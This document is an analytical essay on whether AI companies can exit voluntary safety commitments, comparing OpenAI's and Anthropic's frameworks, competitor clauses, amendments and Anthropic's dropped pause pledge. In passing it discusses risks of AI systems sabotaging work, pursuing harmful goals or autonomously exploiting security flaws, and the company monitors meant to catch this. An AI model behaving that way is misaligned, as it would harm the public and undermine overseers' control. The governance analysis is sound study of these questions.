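# Can AI companies leave their safety commitments? Voluntary frameworks, industry pacts and what would make them binding

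## What have AI companies promised, and in what ways can they get out?

Voluntary AI safety commitments are public promises by the companies that build the most capable AI models, known as frontier models. The companies promise to test these models for severe dangers, guard them against theft and misuse and, in some cases, hold them back. Most of these promises date from 2023 or later, and no law required them. A company can therefore drop almost any of them by resigning from a pact, editing its own policy or not doing the work, each of which is called an exit option.

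### Four kinds of promise

The most detailed promises are in frontier safety frameworks, which companies write on their own. A framework is a company's published policy on how it tests its most advanced models for severe risks and what safeguards it will then apply. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework. Most frameworks focus on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and models that act autonomously, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. They differ in how often the company tests and how drastic the remedies are. Some go as far as deleting a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), while others stop at pausing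 development.

Companies have also signed pledges with governments. On 21 July 2023, as the law firm Crowell & Moring recorded in *Private Sector Helps Lead the Way* (2023), Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made a set of commitments to the Biden administration. The text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contains eight pledges. The companies promised to:

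- have insiders and outsiders attack their models in search of flaws, a practice called red-teaming
- share information about risks with one another and with governments
- protect unreleased model weights
- reward outsiders who report weaknesses
- help people recognise AI-generated sound and images
- publish reports on what their models can and cannot do
- study harms to society
- build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change

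Pledges about particular models covered only models more powerful than any already released, so they did not apply to GPT-4 or Claude 2. Eight more companies signed on 12 September (*Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). For these companies, the threshold was the most advanced model the company itself had produced, rather than the most advanced in the industry (*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, 2025).

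The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, go further than the eight White House pledges, none of which would stop a company from developing or deploying a model. Four more companies have joined since. The signatories promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025, and to set thresholds beyond which they would consider a risk intolerable. "In the extreme", they committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below those thresholds (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, from the copy in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents).

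Joining an industry body is a looser commitment. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the main one, the Frontier Model Forum, in July 2023. The White House signatories had promised to "establish or join a forum" for shared safety standards, so a signatory that left the Forum without joining something similar would also break that pledge.

Finally, some codes are voluntary but backed by a law. The main example is the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which gives companies one way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act.

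The frameworks and the two government pledges contain most of the specific promises that no law required. They include very few terms on how a company can leave or how its promises would be enforced.

| Commitment | Date | Parties | Withdrawal | Penalty | Outside judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company frameworks | From September 2023 | One company each | The company can rewrite its own text | None of its own; California law adds duties for large developers | The company decides, in some cases with outside review |
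| White House commitments | 21 July and 12 September 2023 | US government; 7 companies, then 15 | No clause; the pledges end when similar regulation arrives | None | None |
| Seoul commitments | 21 May 2024 | UK and South Korean governments; 16 companies, then 20 | No clause; approaches "may evolve" if the company gives public reasons | None | None |

According to the political scientist Mark Bovens, accountability requires that outsiders can observe the conduct, that a competent body can demand a justification for it, and that this body can impose consequences. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) applies this test and others to six arrangements for governing AI, from sentencing software to medical devices, and describes the voluntary commitments of frontier companies as the weakest institutional design of the six. As the table shows, the Seoul signatories owe the public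 some information, but no body can demand more from them or impose consequences.

### How a framework works

A framework is a series of conditional promises, starting with a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability that triggers stronger safeguards or a halt. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) collects the companies' wording. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021. It reaches the "Critical" threshold if it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the whole engineering process without human intervention.

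Companies then test the model before release, and often during training and afterwards. Testers have to draw out everything the model can do, because a weak attempt would make it look safer than it is.

OpenAI requires safeguards for models that cross its High or Critical thresholds. A High model needs protections against misuse before release and suitable security during development. A Critical model needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

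The final step is a pause commitment, a promise to stop if the safeguards are not ready. The other commitments get their force from this one, but it is often missing. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. By METR's lists, only six companies had both kinds of condition as well as capability thresholds in December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Anthropic and Meta have since loosened their commitments.

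OpenAI went through these steps in public in the summer of 2026 with its Astra model. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 7 August that the company could not rule out Critical abilities in cyberattack and was pausing work and slowing the model down. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model met the Critical threshold. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. It was the first model OpenAI had put at that level, which required stronger safeguards.

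In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin reported on 18 August that one such safeguard, OpenAI's new monitoring, had a computing overhead of about 20%, and that the company was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had set the threshold, run the tests, judged the result and chosen the safeguards, and it could rewrite the rules while it was still assessing the model under them.

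Twelve companies have published a safety framework: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. METR counted those twelve in December 2025. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, gathered every public version up to July 2026 and still found twelve.

### Eight ways out

The simplest way to avoid a commitment is never to join. A pledge doesn't bind companies that didn't make it, so those visibly missing from the list of signatories face criticism at most. However, a company that declines to sign the EU code still has to obey the AI Act.

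Partial compliance is harder to detect. Cohere, a Canadian developer, signed at Seoul and later published a framework. By METR's count, that framework has no capability thresholds and no conditions for halting deployment or development, although the Seoul text calls for thresholds and a halt. Cohere still appears on lists of companies with a framework, so readers have to compare the two documents to see what is missing.

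Formal withdrawal is the most conspicuous exit. The White House and Seoul texts have no withdrawal clause, so there is no notice period or procedure, and a company would only have to announce that it was leaving. But the announcement would bring headlines and awkward questions from governments, customers and staff, which gives a company that wants out good reason to look for a quieter route.

One way a company can get out of a commitment is to amend it. All twelve frameworks provide for updates, and each company decides what its own updates say. METR's *Published company policies* shows that Anthropic's policy went through nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. Anyone could compare two versions line by line, but most readers will rely on the company's own summary of what changed.

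Zhu measured how reliable such summaries are. Eight revisions that came with some public account contained 392 substantive changes. In those accounts, the companies failed to identify 64% of the changes, or 30% if a vague mention of the affected group of promises counts as disclosure. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published no account of any of its four revisions. Companies failed to identify 70% of weakened promises and 52% of strengthened ones, though the gap nearly disappears under the more generous count. Anthropic's Claude models did much of the coding under Zhu's direction and no second person coded independently, so I would not rely on the exact percentages.

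Since January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has required a large frontier developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new text and a justification within thirty days. The developer does not have to list each change.

A company can get out of a commitment without rewriting it by using an exception already in the text. OpenAI's framework, for example, has a competitor clause that lets the company adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protections. The clause is public, but OpenAI judges whether its conditions have been met, and outsiders depend on OpenAI to tell them when it has used the clause. Using the clause does only modest harm to the company's reputation, since it can truthfully reply that it followed its own rules.

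Reinterpretation is even harder to see. Many thresholds depend on words such as "meaningful" or "significantly", which a company under pressure can read more narrowly than it did a year earlier. Staff involved in the decision will know, but outsiders can only argue about the wording. Some revisions make reinterpretation easier. Google DeepMind once defined a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research as progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" from 2020–2024 rates. Zhu found that the company's 2025 revision dropped both the figure and the dates, so the threshold no longer indicates how much acceleration "substantially" means.

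A promise can also lapse. The White House signatories intended their commitments to last until regulations on "substantially the same issues" came into force. The document does not specify which country's regulations would count or who decides when the condition is met. A company could treat its pledges as over because of Californian or European law, without penalty and without telling anyone.

Finally, a company can leave a promise in place and not keep it. How easily outsiders can tell depends on what it promised. They can easily check whether a company has published a safety framework, and METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six Seoul signatories that have not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Two others partly complied. IBM summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs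 on devices. The Seoul text sets no penalty for any of these companies. When a promise concerns internal conduct, such as how well a company guards its model weights or how thoroughly it tests, usually only insiders can tell whether it is kept.

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025) explains that the law also forbids them to make materially false or misleading statements about their compliance, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. A large developer that breaks its framework now risks violating the law, while one that rewrites the framework beforehand has to explain the change publicly. This gives a company that is struggling to comply a reason to amend its framework before breaking it.

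### Does an easy exit help or hurt?

Companies may be willing to make these promises only because they are free to leave them. The Seoul signatories included American, Chinese and Emirati companies, some of them direct rivals, and all accepted a commitment that could require them not to build a model at all. Their lawyers probably wouldn't have agreed to that if breaking it carried fines. In the UK government's announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), Gillian Hadfield, then at the University of Toronto, praised the commitments for "offering flexibility to allow for change as the landscape evolves". On this view, an easy exit strengthens a pact because more companies join, they promise more, and critics and lawmakers get a public text to hold them to.

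Alternatively, the freedom to leave may weaken the promises, because a company that can drop a commitment as soon as it becomes expensive has accepted very little constraint. The commitment may also do harm if governments delay legislation because of it. In the announcement of the Seoul commitments, Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio welcomed them but said that other regulatory measures would have to accompany them. The White House called its 2023 pledges only a first step towards binding obligations.

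Zhu found that 230 of 306 substantive changes to existing promises weakened a promise, removed it or moved it to another document. This seems to support the pessimists, but the companies also added 173 new promises, and a count of revisions can't show whether they would have made the original ones if they couldn't back out later. The better test is how a company behaves when a safeguard is burdensome and a rival is close behind.

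## What do the documents say about changing or suspending a commitment?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both written rules for when a safeguard is slow to build and a rival has already released its model. OpenAI starts with strict safeguards and may lower them if a rival is lax. Anthropic used to have a similar rule, but since February 2026 it has started with more modest promises and promises more only if it has a clear lead or its rivals are careful too. Although neither framework is a contract, because no other party has signed it, it helps to read both as a lawyer would read one, checking when a promise stops applying and who can rewrite or interpret it.

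### OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival is lax

The competitor clause in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the heading "Marginal risk", which means the risk a model adds to what rivals' models already cause. It covers a rival that develops or releases a model with High or Critical capability without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI may then lower the safeguards it requires for that type of capability, such as cyberattack, if it meets four conditions:

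- It has rigorously confirmed that the rival has done this.
- It publicly acknowledges that it is making the change.
- It judges that the change will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- It keeps its own safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to back up that claim.

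OpenAI is most likely to want to use the clause when the rival has almost no safeguards, and staying more protective than the rival is then easy. The main limit is then OpenAI's own judgement that overall risk won't rise. OpenAI could argue that attackers already have the rival's model and would gain little from a second one. That argument would fail if the rival later withdrew its model or protected it properly, but the clause has no provision for restoring the old safeguards.

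If every company had this clause and obeyed it, companies couldn't keep weakening their safeguards in response to one another, because each would have to keep its safeguards stronger than those of the company it was responding to. But a single company without such a rule can weaken its safeguards much further, which would allow all the others to lower theirs to just above that level.

*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's post announcing the new version, describes the clause more narrowly than it is written. The post mentions only rivals that release a "high-risk" system, but the clause also covers Critical systems and rivals that have developed a model without releasing it. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing even a model with "critical risk" if a rival had released a similar one, whereas it had previously ruled out anything above "medium risk".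 This slightly overstates the change, because OpenAI used to measure risk after adding safeguards, and now classifies what a model can do without them before assessing whether the safeguards are good enough.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary that harshly criticized the 2025 text, still welcomed the clause's promise to announce any change and share evidence, partly because the clause makes it easier for OpenAI to admit that its safeguards are inadequate. But it doubted that OpenAI would stay more protective than its rival.

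OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using the clause. Its Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders, judges whether the safeguards for a release are sufficient. One factor it weighs is the baseline risk from other companies' models, including any public evidence of how well those companies safeguard them. A rival's careless release could therefore lead the group to accept safeguards it would otherwise have found insufficient. OpenAI would not have formally lowered a requirement, so the clause's four conditions would not apply. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, but it may summarise or redact it.

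### Anthropic's clause grew from an emergency exception

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, who work with the research organisation GovAI, traces how Anthropic's treatment of rivals changed. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". Its example was a bad actor scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, where AI would help to stop it.

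The second version, in October 2024, set a much looser condition, which no longer required a reckless rival to be on the brink of causing a catastrophe. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protections. In return, it promised to invest significantly in persuading the US government to act.

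Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still opened with a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The exception remained in a footnote, which, as Williams and Freund point out, made each of those promises conditional in principle.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) turned this arrangement round. Anthropic argued that if it paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace. It therefore separated what it would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do, and said it could not commit to the latter unilaterally. An appendix, "Commitments Related to Competitors", sets out when Anthropic will hold itself to more:

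| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Will it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, until it has the argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make strong arguments for its safety | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it has caught up |
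| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

Both promises to delay depend on the phrase "highly capable", which Anthropic has redefined twice. In February 2026, it meant a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Under version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from April, models qualified if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. They also qualified if progress ran at double the rate Anthropic would expect without AI's help and automation was plausibly responsible for much of the increase. Doubling is a demanding standard because progress compounds. If a normal year brought a ninefold gain in effective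 scale, a year at double speed would bring an 81-fold gain.

In July, version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* ruled out one way of meeting the test. AI tools could be making progress much faster than it would otherwise be while other sources of progress are running out, so that the overall pace is flat or falling. This could have met the test under April's wording, but Anthropic now says it doesn't, because it wants the threshold to mark the start of runaway acceleration. That may be a sensible way to define the danger, but it also means Anthropic would have no duty under the appendix to delay in this situation, even with a clear lead. The change was made outside the appendix, so a reader who checked only the appendix for changes would miss it.

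### Starting high or starting low

Williams and Freund describe version 3 of Anthropic's policy as a change of baseline. The old policy started from a high level of safeguards and let the company lower it if competitors were lax. The new policy starts from a lower level, and Anthropic adds stronger safeguards if others do so or if it has a clear lead.

If a company always knew what its rivals were doing, the two approaches might lead to much the same result, but they differ when it can't always tell. Suppose that rivals are careful half the time, and that the company has a 50% chance of finding out whether they are, regardless of which is true. If it starts with strong safeguards, it lowers them only when rivals are lax and it can confirm this, so it keeps them three-quarters of the time. If it starts with weaker safeguards, it strengthens them only when rivals are careful and it can confirm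 this, which is a quarter of the time. With perfect information, it would have strong safeguards half the time under either approach.

These numbers are invented, but Anthropic warns in its appendix that it will often lack the information to know whether a scenario applies and will have to use its best judgement. Companies don't usually tell their rivals how they guard model weights or how much their monitoring covers.

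A company that starts with strong commitments also has to act to get out of them. Under OpenAI's clause, it has to gather evidence and make an announcement, which journalists and regulators can then question. A company that starts with weaker commitments only has to conclude that the conditions for doing more are absent, and it may never need to announce that conclusion. But Williams and Freund worry that strong initial commitments with an escape clause give a company a reason to argue that its model adds little risk when it actually adds a lot.

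Both approaches give the least careful competitor a great deal of influence. OpenAI needs to find only one lax rival before it can change its commitments. Anthropic promises to match its competitors' precautions only if all those at the frontier are careful. If there were three such competitors, and each was careful half the time, independently of the others, all three would be careful at once only one time in eight.

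Whatever its rivals do, Anthropic still promises to maintain its existing protections against people using its models to make known types of chemical and biological weapons. These protections, which it calls ASL-3, include filters on what goes into and out of the model, controls on who gets exemptions from the filters, and security measures against theft. The new policy has no clause for lowering them if a rival is lax. For this danger, Anthropic's text now depends less on what competitors do than OpenAI's does.

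### Who can rewrite the rules, and how quickly?

Anthropic has a written procedure for amending its policy. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, propose a change. The board must then approve it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects most of Anthropic's directors. The company promises to record the differences in a changelog and to publish the new text by the day it takes effect.

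There is no notice period, so Anthropic could publish a change, put it into effect and release a model under the new rules on the same day. California's law wouldn't prevent this, since it gives a company thirty days to publish material changes.

If Anthropic relies heavily on marginal risk to justify going ahead, both the board and the Trust have to approve the Risk Report, the document in which the company assesses the dangers of its models. But the Trust has only a right to be consulted on amendments to the policy, so the board could remove this approval power over the Trust's objection. Directors might hesitate to overrule the Trust, since it elects most of them, but the policy doesn't require them to defer to it.

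Anthropic documents small changes to its policy better than large ones. Its page of policy versions (Anthropic, 2026) lists marked-up comparisons for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but none for version 3.0, which replaced most of the text. The changelog entry for version 3.0 is two sentences long and refers to a separate summary. Readers who want to know which promises disappeared have to compare the versions themselves, although a marked-up copy of such an extensive rewrite might be nearly unreadable.

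An amendment can also relax a rule that the company has just failed to meet. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. At the same time, it published a new version of the policy that extended the interval to six months. Anthropic said it made the change because frequent deadlines led to rushed tests. The delay was trivial, but a company could excuse a more serious failure in the same way and still publish an accurate changelog.

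Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, is easier to change because the company doesn't treat the goals as hard commitments. Anthropic says only that it will "strive to avoid" making a goal less ambitious simply because it can't achieve it. But it keeps the old wording. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), for example, includes the original text of a goal to beat outside testers at finding ways around Anthropic's filters, with a target date of January 2027, next to the company's account of how it finished in October 2026. Keeping the original text lets readers check whether a company met the goal it first set or a later, easier one.

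OpenAI's main text has much less on amendment. The Safety Advisory Group can recommend updates after it reviews new research, but the text contains no notice period and no promise to list every change. The 2025 version came with a log of what OpenAI considered the key changes. OpenAI calls the framework a living document, and wrote in 2025 that it expected to update it again before any model reached Critical capability. It seems not to have done so in time for Astra, since it still linked to its April 2025 announcement of the framework when it classified the model as Critical.

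OpenAI and Anthropic now each keep a legal compliance document separate from their voluntary safety framework. OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how it meets Californian and European requirements, and described its Preparedness Framework as including practices that go beyond the law. A promise that appears only in the voluntary document may therefore be easier to amend, because a regulator may not treat it as one of the company's legal obligations.

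### Who decides what the words mean?

Before OpenAI releases a High model, its safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Much of the framework depends on that phrase, but OpenAI doesn't define how much risk may remain or how confident it has to be. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that this standard would fit any dangerous capability. It also points out that the High threshold for biology could mean helping 0.01% of novices to make a weapon, or all of them.

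OpenAI gives a precise threshold for one sign of Critical capability in AI self-improvement, which is a generational leap in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 (four weeks, for example), sustained for several months. It has no comparable figure for safeguards, and plans to choose a measure and a pass mark for each one when it prepares a deployment. This lets OpenAI tailor the test to the danger, but it also means setting the pass mark when it already knows which model it wants to release.

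Anthropic commits more firmly to some measures than to others. It says it "will" maintain its ASL-3 protections. It "expects" to meet its own industry-wide recommendations on known chemical and biological weapons, but does not guarantee that it will. For AI that can automate research, it "broadly expects" to lead the industry in reducing risk, but says it cannot guarantee how safe such AI will be. Quoting these expectations without the disclaimers would overstate the policy.

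There are good reasons for some of this vagueness. In 2024, Anthropic dropped a rule about spending 1% of computing power on drawing out a model's abilities, and another that required a sixfold safety buffer between tests. It explained that specific methods go out of date and that the science couldn't yet support a precise buffer. A bad number can be worse than a vague word like "sufficient", but vague wording means outsiders can rarely prove a breach.

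Company insiders settle most disputes about what a commitment means. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, leadership accepts or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the decision. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer judges how to interpret the policy, and decides with the chief executive whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and the Trust normally hear about that decision afterwards.

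Outsiders have a limited role. OpenAI will have third parties test a model's dangerous capabilities if it decides the release warrants it, and if such testing is available and feasible. Anthropic commissions a yearly review of whether it followed its main procedures, but the review doesn't cover whether its decisions were good. It has also promised an outside review of any significantly redacted Risk Report that covers a highly capable model. Since April 2026, the Trust has been able to request a review of other reports and has had to approve the choice of reviewer. Reviewers can publish their disagreements, but they can't stop a release.

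Employees may be better placed to notice a strained interpretation. Both companies have channels for reporting suspected violations, and Anthropic promises to show its full Risk Reports to at least 200 employees. Until July 2026, it promised to show the full reports to all staff with regular clearance. Those staff now receive a version with minimal redactions.

### A worked example

Suppose a company has just finished a model that would give novices real help in making a known biological weapon. Its filters against misuse are half-built, and a rival has released an equally capable model with no filters. The company wants to release its model now without breaking its framework. This example leaves aside whether the law would allow the release.

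OpenAI would have several ways to go ahead:

1. The Safety Advisory Group could decide that the model isn't High. Test results inform this decision, but the group may also consider how reliable the tests were and any other evidence.
2. If the model is High, the group could find that the safeguards already in place are sufficient, counting the rival's release as part of the baseline risk.
3. The group could recommend a narrower release, for example to trusted customers only, if it thinks this would reduce the risk enough.
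4. OpenAI could use the competitor clause. A rival with no filters makes it easy to stay more protective, so OpenAI would mainly have to satisfy itself that overall risk won't meaningfully rise, and then announce the change.
5. Leadership could reject a recommendation to wait, subject to the board committee's oversight.
6. OpenAI could amend the framework before the release.

Of these options, only the competitor clause requires OpenAI to announce that it has lowered its safeguards because of a rival. That gives OpenAI a reason to rely on the Safety Advisory Group's ordinary judgement instead, since the group can consider the same rival with less publicity.

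If the model had reached Critical instead, OpenAI would have to halt development until it had specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI would write that standard itself and then have to meet it during development. The competitor clause also covers Critical capability. It allows OpenAI to adjust "the level of safeguards", but it isn't clear whether that includes lifting a halt.

Anthropic would find the biological model harder to release because it has promised protections at least as strong as ASL-3 whatever its rivals do. It might argue that a brief gap in protection is compatible with a promise to maintain robust measures "over time", or it could amend the policy. Williams and Freund also note that the new text leaves it unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it couldn't meet even these unconditional commitments.

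If the model is instead dangerous because it can automate AI research, and is therefore "highly capable", the rival's release means that none of the commitments in the appendix apply any longer. The rival's model is equally capable, so Anthropic has no clear lead and no duty to delay on that ground. The rival lacks comparable safeguards, so not all competitors are careful, and Anthropic no longer has a duty to match them. The rival also has no better safeguard for Anthropic to copy.

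Anthropic would still have to monitor its internal AI development closely, assess its models' alignment and publish a Risk Report, as it has promised to do at this threshold. If it relied partly on marginal risk while the danger from the whole industry was high, it would have to explain how its safeguards compared with its competitors' and what it had done to encourage regulation. If marginal risk played a major role in the decision, the board and the Trust would have to approve the report. This is the strongest check in either company's text, because people outside the management team could refuse approval. However, Anthropic publishes Risk Reports only every three to six months. A model released between reports may need only a shorter analysis, and the policy doesn't clearly extend the approval rule to these analyses.

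In April 2026, Anthropic added to its policy that it remains free to be more cautious than the policy requires. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that in November the company postponed its latest frontier model by six weeks to work on new protections. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay could grow if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

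## Why did Anthropic drop its commitment to pause?

Until February 2026, Anthropic had promised to delay a dangerous model. It can still choose to, but it dropped the promise, mainly because it had decided that pausing alone would give less careful developers the lead. It also thought the threat of a pause was making it harder to judge its own models honestly. And it might have had to pause fairly soon. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of the policy, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years, and that he saw no way to have the expected safeguards ready by then without halting or drastically slowing development.

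### What Anthropic had promised

In the first version of its policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, loosely based on the levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Each level had its own security measures and safeguards. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling" of its models, or delay their release, whenever it could build them faster than it could meet the safety rules for their level.

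The policy also set out how a pause would begin. Anthropic would test a model every three months, and also whenever its effective compute (a measure of both computing power and better algorithms) grew fourfold. If a test gave an early warning and the next level's safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would stop training until it had either shown that the warning was false or put the safeguards in place. If a model had already passed the threshold during training, Anthropic would lock down its weights and consider deleting them. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

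Anthropic said it expected most updates to the policy to be "incremental", such as adding a level or adjusting a test. It also said in a footnote that if other companies' language models posed a catastrophic risk, that would not make it acceptable for Anthropic's to do the same.

Anthropic and its staff drew attention to the promise. The company called the pause commitment perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect" in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, and said it was adopting the policy unilaterally. In October 2023, Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, wrote a forum post titled "RSPs are pauses done right" (listed in GreaterWrong's *Responsible Scaling Policies*, 2023). When a critic complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear" and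 that the critic can't have read the policy.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted that exchange in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), along with the recollections of Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong. Habryka says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, as Odysseus had himself bound so that he couldn't follow the Sirens. Some told him they were ready to pause if they couldn't protect their models from state-backed hackers.

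Anthropic had already loosened parts of the policy before 2026. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) shows that in March 2025 the company dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before it developed models at the level below. In May 2025, the month it first switched on its ASL-3 protections, it decided that they did not have to stop theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic gave reasons for both changes, including that few employees would be capable of stealing a model, but it eased each requirement shortly before it would have applied.

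### What changed in version 3.0

The table compares version 3.0 with its predecessor, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025).

| Subject | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | A commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards | No general commitment; Anthropic promises delays only in two situations that depend on competitors |
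| Theft of models by states | Protection required, at minimum, once AI dramatically speeds up AI progress | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| AI that does AI research | Two thresholds: replacing an entry-level remote researcher, and dramatically speeding up progress | One threshold: compressing two years of progress into one |
| Argument that a model is safe | An "affirmative case" required at the lower AI research threshold | A "strong argument", recommended to the whole industry |
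| Weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Chemical and biological |
| Sabotage by AI systems | No separate threshold | A new threshold |
| Safety goals | No equivalent document | A public Frontier Safety Roadmap |
| Reporting | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | Risk Reports on all public models, and some internal ones, every three to six months |

The security standard that Anthropic moved into its recommendations would protect model weights from state-level attackers, and is roughly Level 4 on a security scale devised by RAND, a research organisation. In May 2025, Anthropic said it believed its required safeguards were achievable with enough investment and planning. Nine months later, it argued that a company might be unable to meet the higher standards alone, and quoted RAND's view that Level 5 is "currently not possible". That view only partly supports the argument,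 because the old policy's minimum was Level 4. Level 5 is relevant because Anthropic had warned that it might need to go higher, but the announcement contains no similar evidence that Level 4 was out of reach.

When Anthropic merged its two AI research thresholds, it kept the measure it had used for the higher one and dropped the lower one. It also dropped the requirement for an affirmative case, in which it would have had to explain how it had reduced the risk from models with harmful goals to an acceptable level.

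Anthropic may have been close to having to make such a case publicly. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before it published version 3.0, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold, but that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway. Williams and Freund note that the new Risk Reports may contain some of the same analysis, but Anthropic can now publish one without having to argue that the risk is acceptable.

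The Risk Reports do add requirements that the old policy lacked. They cover unreleased models that pose significantly more risk than the public ones, including any that Anthropic uses for large-scale autonomous research. Anthropic has to explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. It also has to admit when a model is dangerous in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from rivals' models. Williams and Freund found that no other frontier company explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way. They also welcomed Anthropic's promise to try to match a rival's better safeguards.

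Anthropic revised the new policy several times over the following months, without restoring the old promise:

- **Version 3.1 (2 April)** specified that doubling the rate of progress meant progress in AI capabilities as a whole, and not just the productivity of researchers.
- **Version 3.2 (29 April)** required regular briefings for the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and gave it more say over outside reviews.
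- **Version 3.3 (26 May)** revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, and the rules for reporting on individual models between Risk Reports.

On the day of the first revision, Anthropic also announced that it had met two Roadmap goals, which were to launch a set of "moonshot" security research projects and to write an internal report on data retention. Launching such projects is much easier than making them work, and Anthropic replaced the launch goal with more detailed ones.

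### Why Anthropic thought a lone pause would backfire

The danger to the public depends on every developer's models, but a pause at Anthropic would affect only its own while its competitors carried on. Anthropic would gradually fall behind the frontier and become less able to study the most advanced models and influence how others handle them. If the companies that overtook it were less careful, the total risk could rise. Anthropic acknowledged in February that this situation "has not yet arisen", but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

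This argument is strongest when several rivals are about level with the company that stops. If Anthropic were far ahead, pausing would slow progress on the most advanced models. Under the new policy, Anthropic still promises a delay when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model.

Karnofsky doubts that a pause would lead other companies to slow down. He thinks some companies close behind would treat it as an opportunity, and that it would probably help them raise money and hire people. He therefore rejects the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, in which all the companies would be better off if they slowed down together but each is tempted to race.

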